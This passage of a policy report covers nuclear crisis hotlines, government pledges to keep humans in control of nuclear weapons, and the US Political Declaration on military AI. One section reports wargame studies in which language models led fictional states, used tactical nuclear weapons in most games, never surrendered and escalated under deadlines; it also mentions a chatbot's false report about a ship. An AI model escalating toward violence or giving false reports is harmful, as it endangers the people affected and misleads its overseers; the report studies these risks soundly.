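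Staff are on duty at the American centre day and night and test the line to Moscow every two hours. Alberque and colleagues found no accusations that either side had broken the launch agreement since New START expired. In November 2024 Russia notified the United States before firing an Oreshnik missile at Ukraine, although the Oreshnik's shorter range probably puts it outside the agreement. The agreement does not cover cruise missiles, including the nuclear-powered one that Putin presented in 2018.

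### When governments used the lines

During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the United States used the hotline to explain the movements of its Mediterranean fleet so that Moscow would not misread them. It used the line again during the 1973 war. On 31 October 2016, President Barack Obama sent Putin a warning about Russian interference in the American election. War on the Rocks describes this as a hotline message, but according to other accounts it went through the cyber channel at the risk reduction centres. The warning came too late to prevent much, since the election was eight days away and hackers had been leaking stolen emails for months.

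The clearest success may be a short message sent on 11 September 2001. American forces had gone on high alert after the terrorist attacks, and Russian officers might have wondered why. The military link in the Pentagon was down, so Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, sent a note through the risk reduction centre saying that the alert was "not directed at Russia", as Gottemoeller and Zhukov recount.

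It is hard to know what would have happened without these messages. In 1967, governments could have communicated through their embassies instead. *Call Me, Maybe?*, a review for the philanthropic organisation Founders Pledge, found a clear theory of how hotlines help but little empirical evidence that they do. Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that the centres have reduced the risk of misunderstanding, but concede that the number of messages does not prove it.

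### The Norwegian rocket and the centre nobody built

The launch of a Norwegian research rocket in January 1995 is somewhat better evidence because we can see where the information stopped. The Norwegian scientists had followed the usual procedure and notified the Russian foreign ministry of the launch, but for reasons still unknown, the notice never reached the defence ministry or the crews watching the warning screens. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it would have arrived if Norway had been able to send it through the Russian risk reduction centre, which is inside the defence ministry. That is plausible, although someone there would still have had to pass it on.

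The scare helped persuade Clinton and Yeltsin to agree in 1998 to a more ambitious measure, sharing early-warning data on missile launches. A memorandum of June 2000 provided for a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would work around the clock. The center would first cover launches of American and Russian long-range missiles, and later add shorter-range missiles and launches by other countries.

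A joint centre could have reduced false alarms by letting each side check its warnings against an independent system, since American and Russian satellites have different hardware and software. A Russian officer who saw a missile on the screen could have asked an American colleague in the same building whether the American system had detected it too. But the officer would have needed American data most when an American attack seemed possible, which is also when there would have been most reason to distrust it. The centre would probably have been most useful for launches by third countries, such as Norway's.

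The centre never opened. Talks stalled in 2001 after George W. Bush took office and gave missile defence a higher priority. The two governments also argued about funding, taxes and liability for accidents. Russia refused to carry out a related agreement on launch notices while the United States pursued missile defences with NATO in Europe. Negotiations continued under Obama, but the two sides gave up after Russia violated the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The dispute over missile defence therefore helped to prevent an arrangement that would have made false alarms less dangerous for both countries. The simpler 1988 agreement survived, probably because it requires so little of either side.

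A working hotline also does not help if the government that made the mistake stays silent. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 km into Pakistani airspace before it crashed. The two militaries have had a hotline since 1971, but India did not use it to warn Pakistan and acknowledged the accident only two days later. The two countries' launch notification agreement does not cover cruise missiles, and it relies on advance notice, which is impossible for an accidental launch.

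### The American and Chinese military lines

China and the United States have signed many agreements on communication, but getting an answer in a crisis has been much harder. They set up a presidential hotline and regular talks on maritime safety in 1998, a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008, and lines for space and cyber security in 2015. They also agreed non-binding rules for encounters at sea and in the air.

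In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island, and American officials could not reach the Chinese leadership by phone. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, remarked that it was sometimes hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin called the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe. China's defence ministry confirmed that Wei had declined the call, and it blamed the American action, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*.

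The way the link works is part of the problem. Under the 2008 agreement, either side must give 48 hours' notice before talking, except in an emergency. Chinese officers also need political approval before they speak to Americans. Fortune (2023) describes a system of slow consultation among political leaders, in which rival generals cannot talk on their own authority. The line has worked in calmer times, and in 2019 China placed a call on it for the first time.

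China has also closed channels deliberately. It suspended most military contacts with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Biden and Xi agreed to restore them in November 2023, and the maritime talks resumed the next April. A working group on crisis communication, which first met in 2020 before China cancelled it, met again in October 2024.

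Contacts increased in 2026. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The presidents also agreed on a channel for AI incidents. The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News pointed out that the Chinese announcement left open whether the memorandum would create a new hotline, set procedures for existing ones or define which events should lead to a call. The White House did not include the memorandum in its list of results.

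The crisis communication group held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and the navies met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, Global Times reports. The navies reviewed the rules for encounters and chose topics for 2027. The Pentagon gave no details of specific agreements from the Washington meeting, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. These meetings may build habits that help later, but they do not yet show that officials would answer an urgent call outside scheduled meetings.

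China has shown that it can give notice of a launch when it wants to. It has had a notification agreement with Russia since 2009. In September 2024 it notified the United States and several other countries before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, its first such test there since 1980. But it has not committed to notifying Washington regularly. Alberque and colleagues suggest this may be because American intelligence would learn from a notice when and where to watch.

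### Do hotlines encourage risk-taking?

Many Chinese officials and scholars think that a hotline makes American behaviour more dangerous. They reason that American commanders may send more ships and spy planes close to China if they know they can phone Beijing when something goes wrong. Unnamed Chinese sources quoted in the American press after the balloon incident described hotlines as a way to make increasingly brazen behaviour seem normal. On this view, the United States should prevent collisions by staying away. After maritime talks in May 2026, the Chinese navy agreed that communication helps to avoid miscalculation but again objected to "close-in reconnaissance", according to Global Times' *Chinese, US militaries hold candid, constructive exchanges on air and maritime safety* (2026).

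American officials answer that an accident can happen no matter who is to blame for the patrols. Ely Ratner, then an assistant secretary of defense, told senators in February 2023 that the lack of communication was "really dangerous". Setopati reports that he also accused China of opening and closing communication lines to show pleasure or displeasure. In July 2026 a Pentagon official, Alvaro Smith, argued at the Chinese embassy that contacts should continue regardless of the state of the wider relationship (*DASW Smith Remarks On U.S.-China Defense Relations at the PRC Embassy*).

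The Chinese argument is coherent, but it holds only if a hotline has a large effect on American behavior. If a hotline halved the chance that a dangerous encounter turns into a fight, it would increase the total risk only if it also led the United States to more than double the number of such encounters. That seems unlikely, since American commanders consider many other things when deciding how often to patrol. The United States also shot down the balloon while most military contacts were suspended, so suspending them did not make it especially cautious.

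But China may not want the total risk to fall. Alberque and colleagues argue that Beijing deliberately makes encounters in disputed areas more dangerous so that the United States and its allies will stay out. If they are right, better explanations of what hotlines do will not change Beijing's mind, because it does not want patrols there to be safe. This reasoning applies much less to false missile alarms. Neither government gains leverage from the chance that a computer fault starts a nuclear war, so launch notices and reports of interference with warning systems should be easier to agree on than rules for the South China Sea.

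### What a useful line needs

Gottemoeller and Zhukov say three things matter to governments: that somebody picks up the message, passes it to the right agencies and does so quickly. The failures above suggest that the two sides also need to know who is writing and agree on what is worth reporting.

A hypothetical case can test these conditions against an event that unfolds at machine speed. At three in the morning, AI software protecting an American missile-warning network detects an intruder and disconnects a ground station within two seconds. Russian software detects the sudden change in American signals and reports that the United States may be preparing for war.

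Moscow could still be sure that a message sent over an encrypted line between known offices came from Washington, which matters more now that anyone can fake a video of a general. But the American staff might be able to report only that a station had gone offline, without knowing whether the cause was Russia, a criminal or an error in their own software. Russian officials could also deny an intrusion in good faith if one of their automated tools had gone further than they intended. Western governments did not publicly blame Russia for the Viasat attack until May 2022, more than two months after it happened.

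Article 3 of the 1971 agreement would arguably require the United States to report the intrusion, but only if it could create a risk of nuclear war. Security software can flag thousands of suspicious events a day, and the article sets no threshold that a duty officer could apply to them. A missile launch is much simpler to define. The American centre gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov figures showing that it sent and received 12,892 New START notices between 2017 and 2022, but only 26 notices about cyber incidents, even counting those exchanged with other European countries. Perhaps few incidents were serious enough to report. Governments also have a motive to keep quiet, because by reporting an intrusion they reveal to the intruder what they have found.

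Staffing is the easiest condition to meet, at least between Washington and Moscow. Officers on duty overnight could send a note within minutes. Between Washington and Beijing, a message might wait for someone with the authority to read it and reply.

No amount of staffing can provide enough time. In Blair's reconstruction of a Russian missile attack, the President has until about minute seventeen to decide. If writing, translating and delivering a message takes five minutes each way, the President could ask Moscow one question and have a few minutes left to consider the answer. If the missile came from a submarine near the coast, the reply might arrive too late. In the invented case, the software has acted before anyone can start writing a message. A message could still influence what people do next, for example by persuading Russia not to disperse its mobile missiles, but not if both sides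 had automated those steps too.

Advance notice avoids this problem because the information is already available when the alarm sounds. A warning system could compare a new launch with a list of announced tests in a fraction of a second. If the 1995 launch had been on such a list, the Russian crews would have known what they were looking at. But governments can announce only what they plan, which excludes accidents, intrusions and software errors. A notice can also make a real attack look harmless. Alberque and colleagues note that the agreement between India and Pakistan allows several launches in one announced period, so one side could fear that the other would hide a surprise attack among its tests.

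## The pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons

Several nuclear-armed governments have promised that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The promise is easy to make because no leader is known to want to hand that decision to a machine. It is much less clear what the promise requires of software that might detect an attack, judge how serious it is and list possible responses before a leader decides.

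### From the 2022 statement to the UN resolution

In a July 2022 working paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France pledged to maintain human control and involvement for all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The three countries repeated the pledge in October 2025 in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), so the second Trump administration has stood by a text from the Biden administration.

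The shorter statement by Biden and Xi in November 2024 affirmed the need to maintain human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". It included China, which had not joined the 2022 pledge, but left out the word "informing". A government could comply with it while letting software handle everything up to the decision. Under the 2022 pledge, people also have to stay involved in the warning and the advice, at least where these are critical.

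Two more nuclear-armed states have since accepted some version of the principle. Pakistan endorsed a document with a similar line at a 2024 summit on military AI, as Su and colleagues note. India told a UN committee on 19 October 2026 that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Russia, Israel and North Korea have not joined any of these statements.

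American law adds a little to the pledge. The defence act that Biden signed in December 2024 made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear order requires "positive human actions". The policy carries no penalty, and it protects the steps after the president's decision better than those before it. A stricter 2023 bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, would have denied federal money for any autonomous system that launched a nuclear weapon, or selected targets for one, without "meaningful human control". The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

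The broadest text is a Mexican-led UN General Assembly resolution of 1 December 2025. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) calls it the Assembly's first attempt to address AI in nuclear command systems. The resolution's text, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025), "demands" human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems themselves. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to voluntarily tell other governments how they carry them out.

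The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. No nuclear-weapon state voted in favour (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, 2026). General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding, and Mexico had assured delegates that the text created no new mechanism or process (United Nations transcript, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025).

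Three governments voted against the resolution on human control and restated their own pledge of human control in the same speech. They said the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the possible benefits of AI. Its scope probably mattered too, because it covers the whole system and asks for published doctrine, whereas the 2022 pledge lets each government decide which actions are "critical". Some of the resolution's supporters found it too weak. Egypt voted for it but regretted how much of its ambition the drafters had given up to win over nuclear-weapon states, which then opposed it or abstained anyway.

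The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. At a conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons made a similar appeal, which also mentioned early-warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026).

### Russia's position

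Russia accepts human control in principle but resists letting others define it. Its diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov set out this position at the UN in October 2025, speaking about AI in weapons generally (Vorontsov, 2025, *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*). He called human control an important limitation but said that states should choose its forms themselves and that direct control "should not be the only option". He saw no convincing grounds for new restrictions. He also objected to summits outside the UN where, in his account, a small group of states writes rules without Russia and then presents them to everyone else.

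Studies by Western institutes, which Su and colleagues summarise, find broad agreement among Russian experts that people should remain central to nuclear decisions. So Russia's refusal to sign probably doesn't mean it plans to automate them. But Moscow has an older reason to avoid a commitment. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system often known as the Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation if a first strike killed the leadership. By most accounts, leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the General Staff, authority would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker, who could launch rockets that broadcast the attack order to the surviving forces.

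Perimeter uses no modern AI, and its designers apparently kept people in the bunker on purpose, but it is still hard to say whether it satisfies the pledge. A person would make the last decision, but that person would be a junior officer, cut off from everyone and acting on a report from automatic sensors that Moscow had been destroyed.

### Which steps the words cover

In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026), a retired US Air Force general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, separates authority over nuclear forces (nuclear command and control) from the hardware and software that support it (NC3 systems). He argues that advanced AI can affect both, in different ways. Biden and Xi addressed the exercise of authority, and the UN resolution also addressed the hardware and software.

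The entries below are approximate and based on a plain reading of the three international texts. Some are open to argument because the governments involved have not published detailed interpretations.

| Step | What AI could do | Biden-Xi statement (2024) | US-British-French pledge (2022) | UN resolution (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence from outside the nuclear system | Summarise reports, translate intercepts | Not covered | Covered only if "critical" | Probably not covered |
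| Detecting a launch | Separate a missile's heat from sunlight and fires | Not covered | Covered if "critical" | Covered |
| Assessing the attack | Merge sensor data and state a level of confidence | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Preparing options | Rank responses, estimate deaths | Probably not covered | Covered | Covered if the planning tool is part of NC3 |
| Deciding | Recommend a response or, in theory, choose one | Covered | Covered | Covered |
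| Sending the order | Route a message around damaged links | Unclear | Covered | Covered |
| Launching | Update targets shortly before launch | Unclear | Covered | Partly covered |

Suppose a state uses AI in the second, third and fourth rows of the table. Early in a crisis, the software receives readings from several satellites, discards a few as noise and reports high confidence that an attack is under way. It then compares forty possible responses and displays the top three. All three are strikes, because its designers programmed it to rank options by how much of the enemy's force each would destroy, and waiting would destroy none of it. The President reads the screen, asks two questions and picks the smallest strike.

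A human made that decision without pressure from any machine, so the government has kept the promise in the Biden-Xi statement. The President could even have refused all three options. But the software had already determined which readings counted and what "best" meant, and the people in the room may not have known that the longer list included waiting. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that such menus leave out creative solutions that people might find. Under the 2022 pledge, officials would at least have to explain what part humans played in producing the screen, though they could answer that an officer was watching it.

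The American military is already using AI near these steps, though public sources do not show exactly where. Strategic Command's commander said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it analyse large streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The previous commander spoke in 2024 of using AI to integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities more effectively. The first rows of the table start with data analysis, though it is far removed from launching missiles.

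Shanahan thinks the most serious risks may come from AI that changes what commanders believe and how fast they must act, including AI in conventional systems that no nuclear rule covers. The false report about a Chinese ship in spring 2026 fits this concern, since the chatbot behind it had no connection to nuclear forces.

### In the loop, on the loop and meaningful control

Engineers and officials use three phrases for human control, and governments often treat them as if they meant the same thing.

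A human is *in the loop* if the system cannot act until a person approves, and *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If a leader is asleep, dead or undecided, a nuclear system with a human in the loop would not launch, but one with a human on the loop could. No government has publicly proposed having a human only on the loop for nuclear launches. The arrangement is common for more routine jobs such as filtering sensor data, where software may process more readings in a second than a person could approve in a day.

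The term *meaningful human control* concerns the quality of a person's involvement. It comes from the debate on autonomous weapons and has no agreed definition. Most versions require that the person understand roughly what the system does, have enough information and time to disagree with its output, and have the authority to stop it. Someone who presses "approve" on every alert is in the loop but may meet none of these conditions.

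Time is the easiest condition to measure. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at a Pakistani air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues report that an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. The adviser had an interest in making the Indian attack sound reckless, but the distances are short enough that the figure could be about right. In 45 seconds a person can approve a computer's assessment but can hardly check it. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use more AI, which would leave its officers formally in control of a judgment they had no time to make.

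Switzerland raised the lack of definition at the UN. It voted for the resolution but complained that the text ignored what is specific about human control of nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). With ordinary weapons, the debate is mostly about whether a person approves each target. With nuclear weapons, planners chose many targets years ago, and the dispute is over whether an attack is really happening.

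### What language models have done in simulated crises

Several researchers have put large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five models that are now obsolete. Each game began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack, and copies of one model then ran eight invented countries for fourteen simulated days. All five models escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict, and they occasionally used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to make it safe and helpful acted most violently.

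Another 2024 study, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with people, which most of this work does not do. In it, 214 national security experts and the models played the same game, set in a fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. Their choices were broadly similar, but the models differed from the experts on particular actions and could be more aggressive depending on the instructions.

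The study most people now cite is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. In it, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each led a fictional nuclear power in a crisis, for example over disputed territory, scarce resources or the survival of its government. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Random accidents sometimes made a move more violent than the model had intended. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

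At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type designed for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 percent. This is a share of games, not of the models' decisions, and it does not measure how often cities were destroyed. All-out nuclear war was rare, and some of it resulted from the random accidents. Even if the 21 games are treated as a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 76 percent to almost 100 percent.

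Two other results may be more useful than the headline finding. No model ever surrendered or fully gave in to an opponent, however badly it was losing. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. If an AI adviser stops being cautious as a deadline approaches, tests without deadlines will make it look safer than it is.

Critics say that we can learn little about real command systems from simulated play, and they are largely right. Nobody has proposed that a chatbot should lead a country. The models had no generals to argue with them and no population to lose, and they may have treated the exercise as fiction, in which nuclear crises tend to include nuclear explosions. Having many nuclear options on a game's escalation ladder also encourages players to use them. Payne's games had no human teams for comparison, so we cannot tell how much of the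 95 percent comes from the models and how much from the rules. A military would also presumably adapt and test a model before using it this way.

The games are better evidence against the weaker claim that training a general-purpose model to be polite and harmless will make it cautious about nuclear weapons. An experiment closer to the real worry would give human teams the same crisis with and without AI advice, plant some errors in the advice, and measure how the teams' decisions change.

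### Stanislav Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

People who argue for human judgment nearly always mention Stanislav Petrov. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow that received data from the new Oko warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Its computers rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

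One reason was that he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, since five would only provoke retaliation. He also knew the system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radars had detected nothing, although it was too early for them to do so. Investigators later concluded that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust.

The episode shows that a person can bring in knowledge that a warning system lacks, such as what an attack would be meant to achieve. It does not prove that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war. He could not launch anything himself, and if he had reported the warning as genuine, more senior officers would still have had to believe it. Within minutes, radars would have shown no missiles, but the officers might still have believed the warning because that autumn was so tense.

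Petrov's case also doesn't prove that having a human in control is enough. Petrov had trained as an engineer, and he later suggested that colleagues with a purely military background might have reported an attack. His best argument was that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, and a programmer could write that rule into software in a few lines.

Petrov doubted the machine because it was new and had known faults, and that distrust is harder to reproduce. An officer who has worked for ten years with a system that has never been wrong will have much less reason to doubt it when it fails. Better software could therefore reduce false alarms but make the remaining ones more convincing.

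### How AI could make nuclear war less likely

Switzerland and Japan shared the complaint of Britain, France and the United States that the UN resolution neglected the benefits of AI. Switzerland thought it could have included more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. The resolution does mention one benefit, that AI might help to verify disarmament.

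The main argument is that software would save time. If it can merge sensor data in thirty seconds instead of three minutes, a president with less than ten minutes to decide gains two and a half minutes. Software could also search for innocent explanations by checking launches against announced tests, or by calculating whether the sun, a cloud and a satellite were in line, as in 1983. But someone has to think of each explanation first. Soviet engineers would presumably have corrected for sunlight reflecting off clouds if they had expected it.

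A state might also miss a real attack. Su and colleagues write that fear of missing a stealthy strike may push states to automate faster. This fear is more reasonable for some states than for others. The United States could still retaliate from submarines if it lost its land-based missiles, so missing a warning would be terrible but would not end deterrence, while launching on a false one might kill hundreds of millions of people. It makes sense for such a state to use AI mainly to cast doubt on alarms. Software could show officers why a warning might be wrong without needing approval, but a person would have to agree before it raised one. A state that fears losing its whole force in one strike might reasonably refuse this arrangement.

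Whether AI lowers the risk overall depends a lot on how governments use the minutes it saves. They could give the leader more time to decide. They could also promise faster retaliation or accept a shorter warning time elsewhere in the system, and end up with no more time than before and less understanding of how the system works.

### Turning the pledge into rules

In Arms Control Today, Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, because states have agreed on no definitions, rules or means of accountability. Several proposals would supply some of these, and they differ mostly in how far outsiders could check compliance.

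The simplest form of the pledge is a list of tasks that software may not do. It might bar AI from authorising a launch, producing a valid launch order, changing the alert level of nuclear forces or telling a leader that an attack is under way before a person has looked at the underlying data. Hardware could enforce the first two bans. Engineers already use one-way links, which let data out of a system but physically cannot carry anything back. An AI program that reads sensor data through such a link can analyse the data but cannot send commands to the sensors. A government could describe this design, and perhaps even show it to a rival, without revealing the software, though the rival would still have to trust that there was no second cable.

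Kimball suggests that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. This is a good idea if the firebreak is much simpler than the system it restrains, such as a switch that can only be closed by hand. If the firebreak is another complicated program, it will be just as hard to inspect as that system, and both could fail for the same reason.

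Common testing standards would come next. Because there have been so few real crises, developers would have to test with simulated attacks, deliberate cyber intrusions and recordings of past false alarms. The officers who use the AI need testing too. Airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A military could similarly plant errors in the AI's assessments during exercises and record how often officers catch them and how long it takes. If officers catch only two in ten, their review adds little. Such a test would provide a numerical measure of "meaningful" control, which none of the official texts includes. Rivals could agree on the method and keep their results secret, though each would then have to take the other's word that it had passed.

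The UN resolution relies on reporting. Outsiders can easily check whether a government has published a policy, but not whether it follows that policy. Publication still gives the government's own legislators and officers something to quote when a programme departs from the policy. States could also report AI failures to one another through the existing risk reduction centres, though they would probably be as reluctant to do so as they are to report cyber incidents.

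Audits could go deeper if the auditors were domestic. In a law for 2022, Congress ordered an independent review of the safety and reliability of American nuclear weapons and their command systems, and a future review could look specifically at AI. Auditors with security clearances could examine code, test records and contracts. Russia and China have no comparable outside body. It seems very unlikely that they or the United States would let foreign inspectors examine their nuclear command software, because an inspector who learned enough to certify the system would also learn how to attack it.

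The most ambitious proposal is a binding ban on letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons, and Kimball would prefer a binding agreement to a coordinated set of promises. Verification would be close to impossible, because a program that recommends a launch may look almost the same as one that orders it. But a ban needs little verification if nobody wants to break it, and this one is in some ways the easiest proposal to accept, because a leader who automated the decision would give up the greatest power of the office. The exception is a state that expects its leaders to be killed before they can order a launch, which is why the Soviet Union built Perimeter.

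The same reasoning does not hold for warning and advice, where each government has good reasons to want faster software than its rivals have and can hide how much it relies on that software. Governments would probably keep to a ban limited to the final decision, but the ban would leave most of the entries in the table above unchanged.

Kimball also urges nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, a change the Pentagon has resisted for decades. Although it doesn't involve software, it would do more for human control than most rules about AI, because officers with an hour to decide could go back to the raw data, telephone Moscow or wait to see whether anything lands.

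## The Political Declaration on military AI and the REAIM summits

In February 2023, the US State Department published its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The second of its twelve points repeated, almost word for word, the 2022 American pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The version that other governments endorsed in November omitted that point.

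The final text still covers nearly everything an armed force might do with AI. "Military AI capabilities" include weapons, tools that advise commanders, systems that merge intelligence data, and even payroll and promotion software, according to *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023), a commentary by two Pentagon officials, one of whom helped develop the text. The declaration is a political commitment and creates no new legal obligations.

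### How the text changed during 2023

The first version extended to other countries the principles that the Pentagon and NATO had already adopted for themselves, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law. The twelve February points appear in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. The final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* has ten measures, and several of the changes made it easier to sign:

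- In February, governments were to publish their principles for military AI. In November they had only to adopt and implement them, and to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the declaration.
- The February text counted "appropriate levels of human judgment" as part of taking care with AI. The November text has the care without the human judgment.
- In February, engineers were to build systems that operators could switch off if they misbehaved. In November, an off switch became one example of a suitable safeguard.
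- A promise to discuss exports of military AI disappeared.

A few changes went the other way. The November text adds that governments should consider using AI to better protect civilians and that training should reduce automation bias.

It is unclear why the nuclear point was dropped. The United States was still interested in the idea, and was also asking other nations to agree that humans remain in control of nuclear weapons, according to CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails*. One plausible reason is that most of the governments it hoped would sign have no nuclear weapons, and a nuclear clause can deter governments from signing, as the organisers of a summit in Seoul found the next year.

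Software that warns of a nuclear attack is still a high-consequence military AI capability, so a ministry that follows the November text should test it carefully and have senior officials oversee it. But the ministry could do both and leave people out of the warning process, which the February text would have discouraged.

### What the ten measures ask of a defence ministry

The declaration has no inspections, so the last column of the table lists what an outsider might learn from public documents.

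| Measure | What a ministry should do | What an outsider could find out |
|---|---|---|
| A. Principles | Adopt principles for military AI and put them into practice | Whether published principles exist |
| B. Legal review | Make sure that its forces use AI lawfully | Whether it has a review procedure, but rarely what a review concluded |
| C. Senior oversight | Have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems | Which officials have to approve a system, if the rules are public |
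| D. Bias | Take active steps to minimise unintended bias | Very little without test data |
| E. Care | Make sure that staff take appropriate care | Almost nothing |
| F. Audit | Keep methods, data sources and documents that its own staff can audit | Almost nothing |
| G. Training | Teach users, and those who approve use, what a system can and cannot do | Perhaps the course material |
| H. Defined uses | Give each system an explicit purpose | Some purposes, from contracts and budgets |
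| I. Testing | Test systems throughout their lives and monitor those that keep learning | The testing policy, and some results if legislators obtain them |
| J. Safeguards | Be able to detect unintended behaviour and respond, for example by switching a system off | Usually nothing until a failure becomes public |

Senior oversight is one of the easier measures to check. Steene and Jenks point out that a Pentagon directive already requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. Anyone can read the directive and ask whether a given weapon went through these reviews. But a government can change its own rules, and according to Fudan University, the Trump administration's Memorandum 11 gives the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive.

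The February text of the measure on audits said only that methods and data should be auditable. The final text narrows this by specifying who should be able to do the auditing, and Steene and Jenks confirm that nobody outside a country's own defence establishment needs to be able to understand or examine the methods and data. Bias is even harder for an outsider to judge. The measure on bias covers only unintended bias, so anyone who found a skewed system would also have to find out whether the ministry intended the skew. As an example of intended bias, Steene and Jenks cite promotion software designed to favour air defence specialists.

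Testing should be stricter where a failure would do more harm, but it covers only a system's "well-defined uses", and many of the problems with general-purpose AI arise outside them. A ministry might approve a chatbot for drafting documents and test it thoroughly for that use. If an analyst then asks it what a Chinese ship is carrying, roughly as happened in spring 2026, those tests are irrelevant. A strict reading of measure H would forbid the analyst's question, but someone would have to enforce that rule on thousands of users.

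The last measure, an off switch, works best for machines that move. Steene and Jenks mention the automatic systems that destroy a space rocket if it goes off course, which react faster than a person could. An off switch is much less useful for a tool that gives advice, because an officer may have acted on the advice or sent it to someone else before anyone notices the error.

### Who endorsed the declaration

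On 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the declaration. About two weeks later the number was 45, Wang reported in the South China Morning Post. It had reached 54 by March 2024, when the State Department hosted a first plenary meeting with 161 participants from 60 countries, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The endorsing states planned three working groups, which Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States would chair.

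China has not endorsed the declaration, and Wang called China "notably absent". Some websites list it as an endorser, probably because it endorsed a different document at the conference in The Hague where the United States unveiled the declaration. Britain and France have endorsed the declaration, but India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia are not on the list that the U.S. State Department (2023) published in November 2023.

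The meetings ended when the American government changed. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reports that the whole process stopped in 2025. At the UN that October, the new administration called efforts to control AI through global bodies counterproductive in its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), while maintaining that the United States sets the "global gold standard" for responsible military use. In January 2026 the Pentagon published an AI strategy that, according to Just Security, limits military AI only to "any lawful use".

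A government could accept that limit and still follow all ten measures, since none of them permits or forbids any particular use. So the strategy doesn't show that American practice has become worse, but it does mean that the United States, which wrote the declaration, no longer runs the meetings where other countries could ask about its practice.

### The REAIM summits

The conference in The Hague was the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a separate series that the Netherlands and South Korea started. Governments attend, as do companies, academics and campaigners. Each summit has produced a non-binding document.

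| Summit | Document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
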